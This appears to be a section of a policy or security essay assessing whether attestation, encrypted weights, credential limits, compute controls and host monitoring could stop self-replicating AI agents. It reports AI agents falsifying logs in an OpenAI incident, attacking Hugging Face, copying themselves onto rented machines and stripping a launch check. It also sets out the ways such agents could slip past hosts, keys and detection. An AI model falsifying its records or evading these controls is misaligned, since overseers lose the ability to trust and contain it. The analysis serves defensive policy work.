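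These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents or the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

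METR's summary of its findings doesn't mention an attestation check. A check at launch would probably have found nothing wrong, because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

### The conditions for stopping a program

For attestation to stop a program from doing something, all of these conditions must hold:

1. The program needs something that another party can withhold. An agent with its own model, money and passwords may need only a machine.
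2. That party demands attestation from everyone who asks. A database that also accepts an ordinary password has left a way round the check.
3. The approved list excludes the program. A list of signing keys, for example, lets through anything an approved developer signs.
4. The measurement covers whatever makes the program unacceptable. PCR0 does not change when an agent's remote model does.
5. Nobody can forge the attestation or relay one from an approved machine.
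6. The program has no unattested substitute. If one host refuses an agent and another accepts it, the agent still runs.

The failure of any one is enough to defeat the control. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six held would be:

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

The real chance may be lower, because an agent or its accomplice can look for the supplier with the weakest check.

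The conditions also have to keep holding, because a party that checks only once has no influence afterwards.

### Whose machine the agent runs on

The table below applies the conditions to the machine, the one thing every agent needs. A dash means the condition doesn't arise because nobody demands attestation.

| Condition | Account at a host that checks | Account at a host that does not | Hijacked machine | Consumer device |
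|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs the machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone demands attestation before the agent can use it | Yes | No | Usually not | No |
| The approved list excludes the agent | If the host approves exact images | — | The owner's image is approved, and the intruder arrives later | — |
| The measurement covers what matters | For changes to the image | — | No, if it dates from before the break-in | — |
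| Nobody can forge or relay the attestation | Usually | — | The intruder can use the machine's genuine one | — |
| No substitute exists | Not while other hosts skip the check | — | — | — |

Suppose a host compares every image with an allow-list, and someone with a paid account submits the altered version of the company's agent. The altered agent does not start if the host approves exact images, but it probably does if the host approves only the base system, because tenants add their own programs later. Palisade's four rented machines all ran Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. A host that measured only the startup image would have found the same approved Ubuntu before and after the agent copied itself in.

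The OpenAI incident shows a different gap, because OpenAI meant to run the agents. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main driver of the incident was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. An allow-list for those machines would have had to include the prototype for OpenAI to test it. Attestation could then have confirmed all 700 agents as approved software while they attacked Hugging Face.

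A limit on what the sandboxes could reach would have been more useful. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but METR understands that the software store was not designed to keep its users apart. Such limits must operate outside the agent's control. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of AI-driven malware in which agents removed part of a software-only launch check, while barriers enforced by the hypervisor held.

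If a host does not check which software its tenants run, anyone who can pay gets a machine. AWS's documentation describes no list of approved tenant software, so an ordinary AWS rental works this way. Attestation can then restrain the agent only through other parties, such as the company's key service. An agent with an open-weight model and its own wallet may never contact that service. The host can still switch off the machine after a complaint.

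One lenient host is enough to undo the refusals of the others. Suppose that 20 companies rent out suitable machines, and that each has a 95% chance of refusing a particular agent, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one accepts it is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

When an intruder hijacks a rented machine, the registered tenant is an innocent customer, and the machine can still pass attestation checks. On a confidential virtual machine, an intruder with administrator rights may even be able to use attestation to obtain the owner's data key, by requesting an attestation document that contains the intruder's own public key. A Nitro enclave is safer in this respect, because an intruder on the parent instance cannot request an attestation document for the enclave.

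An allow-list that the operating system enforces while the machine runs, like the one on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, would be a better defence. Palisade's agents had to start an inference engine on each new machine, and the list could block that program. But some of the most useful targets are servers that already run AI models. An approved inference engine on such a server could load the intruder's weights unless the list covered weights too.

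To run the model on a hijacked server, an agent needs one with enough GPU memory for the model and enough disk space for its weights, which take up about 119 GB for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Air and colleagues say that few servers on the public internet have suitable GPUs. They think that finding such servers that an agent can reach and break into is probably the main barrier to self-replication outside the laboratory.

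The GPU requirement does not apply to household devices, and their owners run them without a hosting company. Google's Play Integrity service only helps apps and online services refuse Android devices that fail its check. A TV box that fails may lose access to a banking app but still run a language model.

华尔街见闻 cites Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that at its peak included more than 2 million, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, they could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, each taking 43 minutes per 1,000 tokens. This assumes that every device is as capable as the TV boxes in the experiment and that the devices in each group have a similarly fast connection to one another.

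Zhou and Freeman expect that such a population might take days to double but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. Manufacturers could build future boxes to run only approved software, but this would reduce their owners' freedom and would not affect the boxes already in use.

### Encrypted model weights

A developer that keeps its model's weights secret is their only supplier. It can use the key-broker systems described earlier to send customers encrypted weights that only an approved program can decrypt. That program can also enforce rules, such as a limit on the number of answers or a ban on exporting the weights.

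Developers already get much of this protection by keeping a model on their own servers. Palisade's Claude and GPT agents received the models' answers but never held the weights, so they could not copy their own models. Key release extends similar protection to servers owned by someone else.

The key protects only the encrypted file. Weights are a list of numbers, and any inference engine that supports the model can load an unencrypted copy without a key. If a developer encrypts all its copies on 1 June, but someone copied the unencrypted file on 31 May, the stolen copy still works. The developer cannot revoke it, and changing the key does not help because the stolen file is not encrypted.

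A developer therefore has to protect the weights from the start of training. This is harder than protecting a finished model on a server, because researchers constantly change the software on a training cluster and often need to examine or modify the weights directly. An allow-list strict enough to prevent theft would interrupt their work many times a day.

Theft of model weights is also permanent, so attacks on TEE hardware are more serious here than for most other secrets. A developer who releases a decryption key in response to a forged attestation cannot make the thief's copy of the weights useless, whereas the company in the running example could re-encrypt its database after a data key leaked. The developer of a valuable model would be sensible to accept only listed machines in guarded buildings, and to require evidence from more than one root of trust, as Apple does on Google Cloud.

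This control does not work on published weights, because the developer has no key to withhold. Every working copy in Palisade's tests used Qwen weights, which anyone can download. In some successful runs, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it.

A closed model can also set up an open one, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 81% of the runs it did not refuse. Anthropic could have stopped the Claude agent by closing the account, but the Qwen copy would have kept running because, as Air and colleagues note, a copy has no outside dependencies once the transfer is complete.

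The value of withholding weights thus depends on how much better the closed model is than open ones. On Palisade's task, Qwen3.6-27B had the same success rate as GPT-5.4, while Opus 4.6 was far ahead of both. The comparison is rough, because the open and closed models used different agent software and the closed ones were installing a larger model. Still, encryption can keep a hostile agent from using a model better than the open ones, though this benefit shrinks as open models catch up.

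### Credentials for outside services

Access to a service is easier to control than access to weights, because the provider does not have to hand over the service itself. A bank, for example, carries out payments itself and can refuse the next one. With the hourly access tokens described earlier, a provider can shut out an altered agent and soon cut off an approved one that proves faulty.

Attestation can constrain autonomous software only if the provider also blocks access that doesn't require it. Palisade's targets stored login details where an agent that had broken in could find them, and any program could use those details to log in. If the login had also required attestation, an unapproved program with the right password could not have logged in. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real web applications rarely expose login details so directly.

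Most services can't demand attestation from everyone, since many customers use ordinary computers or unofficial operating systems, but they could demand it for particular accounts. The company could ask its bank to accept payments from the agent's account only if they came from an enclave with the approved PCR0. Employees would use separate accounts with security keys or some other proof of identity. An altered agent would then have to steal an employee's access or deceive someone into paying. Other customers would notice no difference.

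Approved software can also misuse its legitimate access. OpenAI's agents built their message board with only the permissions needed to install software packages. Attestation would not have distinguished a request for a package from a message to another agent. The remedy is to give each agent narrow permissions and keep different agents' requests separate.

### Computing power

No agent can do without computing power, but there are more substitutes for it than for a secret model or a bank account. Air and colleagues put the rental price of one A100 GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, and a single A100 is enough for Qwen3.6-27B. For a 30-day month, that comes to:

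720 hours × $1 to $2 = $720 to $1,440

The larger Qwen model needs two H100s, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 a month. A small fraud could cover either bill. The smaller models are small enough to run on a top consumer graphics card, so an accomplice could run one at home.

Controlling computing power is more promising for models that need dozens of connected GPUs. Fewer companies rent out such machines, an agent cannot easily assemble them from hijacked parts, and inspectors have fewer sites to visit. A rule that hosts must check the software on large clusters might therefore delay an unapproved copy of a leading model, but it would do little about a model that fits on one GPU.

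The boundary between the two groups is moving. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. They expected small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if improvement continued at its past rate. A threshold based on cluster size would miss these models, however capable they became.

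### Identity checks, payment controls and monitoring

Hosts can restrict customers in other ways, most of which don't require special hardware. Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. The companies would protect sensitive models and equipment, keep records about customers, verify some of what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal relied largely on information that hosts already collect, such as how many chips a customer rents and for how long.

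In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. The identity checks drew on an executive order from January 2021, and the reporting requirement on President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. US sanctions law also forbids companies to serve certain people and organisations, so a host already needs some idea of who its customers are. The remote-access provision in the December defence bill would add a licensing system for some customers of AI chips.

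Each method looks at something different:

| Control | What the host learns | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Who is responsible for the account | An agent that tries to rent under a false name | An agent in an honest customer's account |
| Payment control | Where the money comes from | Rentals with stolen cards or from known criminal wallets | Hijacked machines, and hosts that accept anonymous payment |
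| Usage monitoring | Traffic, power and chip use | Activity that looks unlike normal work | A small agent that resembles an ordinary program |
| Attestation | Which software started | A program that is not on the list | Misconduct by approved software |

An identity check is the best of these for assigning responsibility. If the altered agent defrauds a bank, its measurement shows which image was running but not who started it. A verified name gives the police someone to question. The check may also deter developers from releasing agents anonymously. It fails if the agent recruits a willing person to open the account, or takes over a machine whose owner has already passed the check.

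Payment controls have a similar weakness, and networks that rent out computing power for cryptocurrency without requiring an account avoid both kinds of control. Payment controls matter most for an agent that has to pay its own bills. An agent on a hijacked machine leaves the bill to the owner, who may notice an unexpected charge before the host notices any other sign of a problem.

Monitoring can reveal an agent that uses a legitimate account. Air and colleagues list signs of replication such as very large file transfers, new model-serving processes and unusual GPU use, but these are also routine in AI work. Detection is also too slow, because each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report cited in the paper. That allows at least 240 rounds of copying, so the supply of vulnerable machines would limit the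 spread long before detection did.

The agent must not be able to alter the records. METR found that agents in the OpenAI incident had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A log outside the sandbox would be harder for an agent to change. Attestation can help by showing which logging program started and whether anyone replaced it, as long as the log also captures what the agent does after startup.

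The methods therefore work better together. The host could verify every customer and monitor everyone's traffic, but demand attestation only for a large cluster or a particularly dangerous model. None of these methods would have flagged the start of Palisade's chain, because Palisade was a genuine customer that had paid for all four machines. They also would not have kept OpenAI from starting its own agents.

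### The benefit and who pays for it

Supporters of attestation can argue that an incomplete barrier is still useful. An agent that can't use the best model has to use a weaker one, and an agent that no large host will accept may end up on slow or unreliable machines. Each change takes time and gives someone another chance to notice. In the extreme case, the TV boxes would free an agent from every host, but each group of 15 would produce only 0.39 tokens a second.

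Attestation can also be used with little slowdown or expense. With tuned software, the confidential mode on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs slowed long answers by about 1 to 3%. A company that already uses an enclave to protect its customers' data can add a condition to its key policy without buying anything. That condition helps protect against an altered version of the company's own agent, a more ordinary danger than an agent that copies itself around the world.

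The main objection is that hostile software can avoid the check, while honest tenants have to pass it every time. Suppose that a cloud has a million machines and 10 of them run dangerous agents. A check catches 90% of these agents and wrongly refuses 0.1% of honest tenants:

10 × 90% = 9 dangerous agents

999,990 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000 honest tenants

The check would turn away about 111 honest tenants for every dangerous agent it turned away, and the nine agents it turned away could try another host. An allow-list could do worse, since it refuses all unreviewed software.

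This objection is convincing against a rule that every host must approve every program. Such a rule would burden all tenants, and it would work only if nearly all hosts followed it and agents could not use hijacked or household machines instead. The objection is much weaker against key release. A developer that requires attestation before releasing the keys to its encrypted weights burdens only customers who want to run that model on their own machines, and the check is useful even if no one else adopts it.

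The same is true of a bank that requires attestation for payments by a customer's agent, although the bank could use the requirement to block safe agents that don't come from its business partners.
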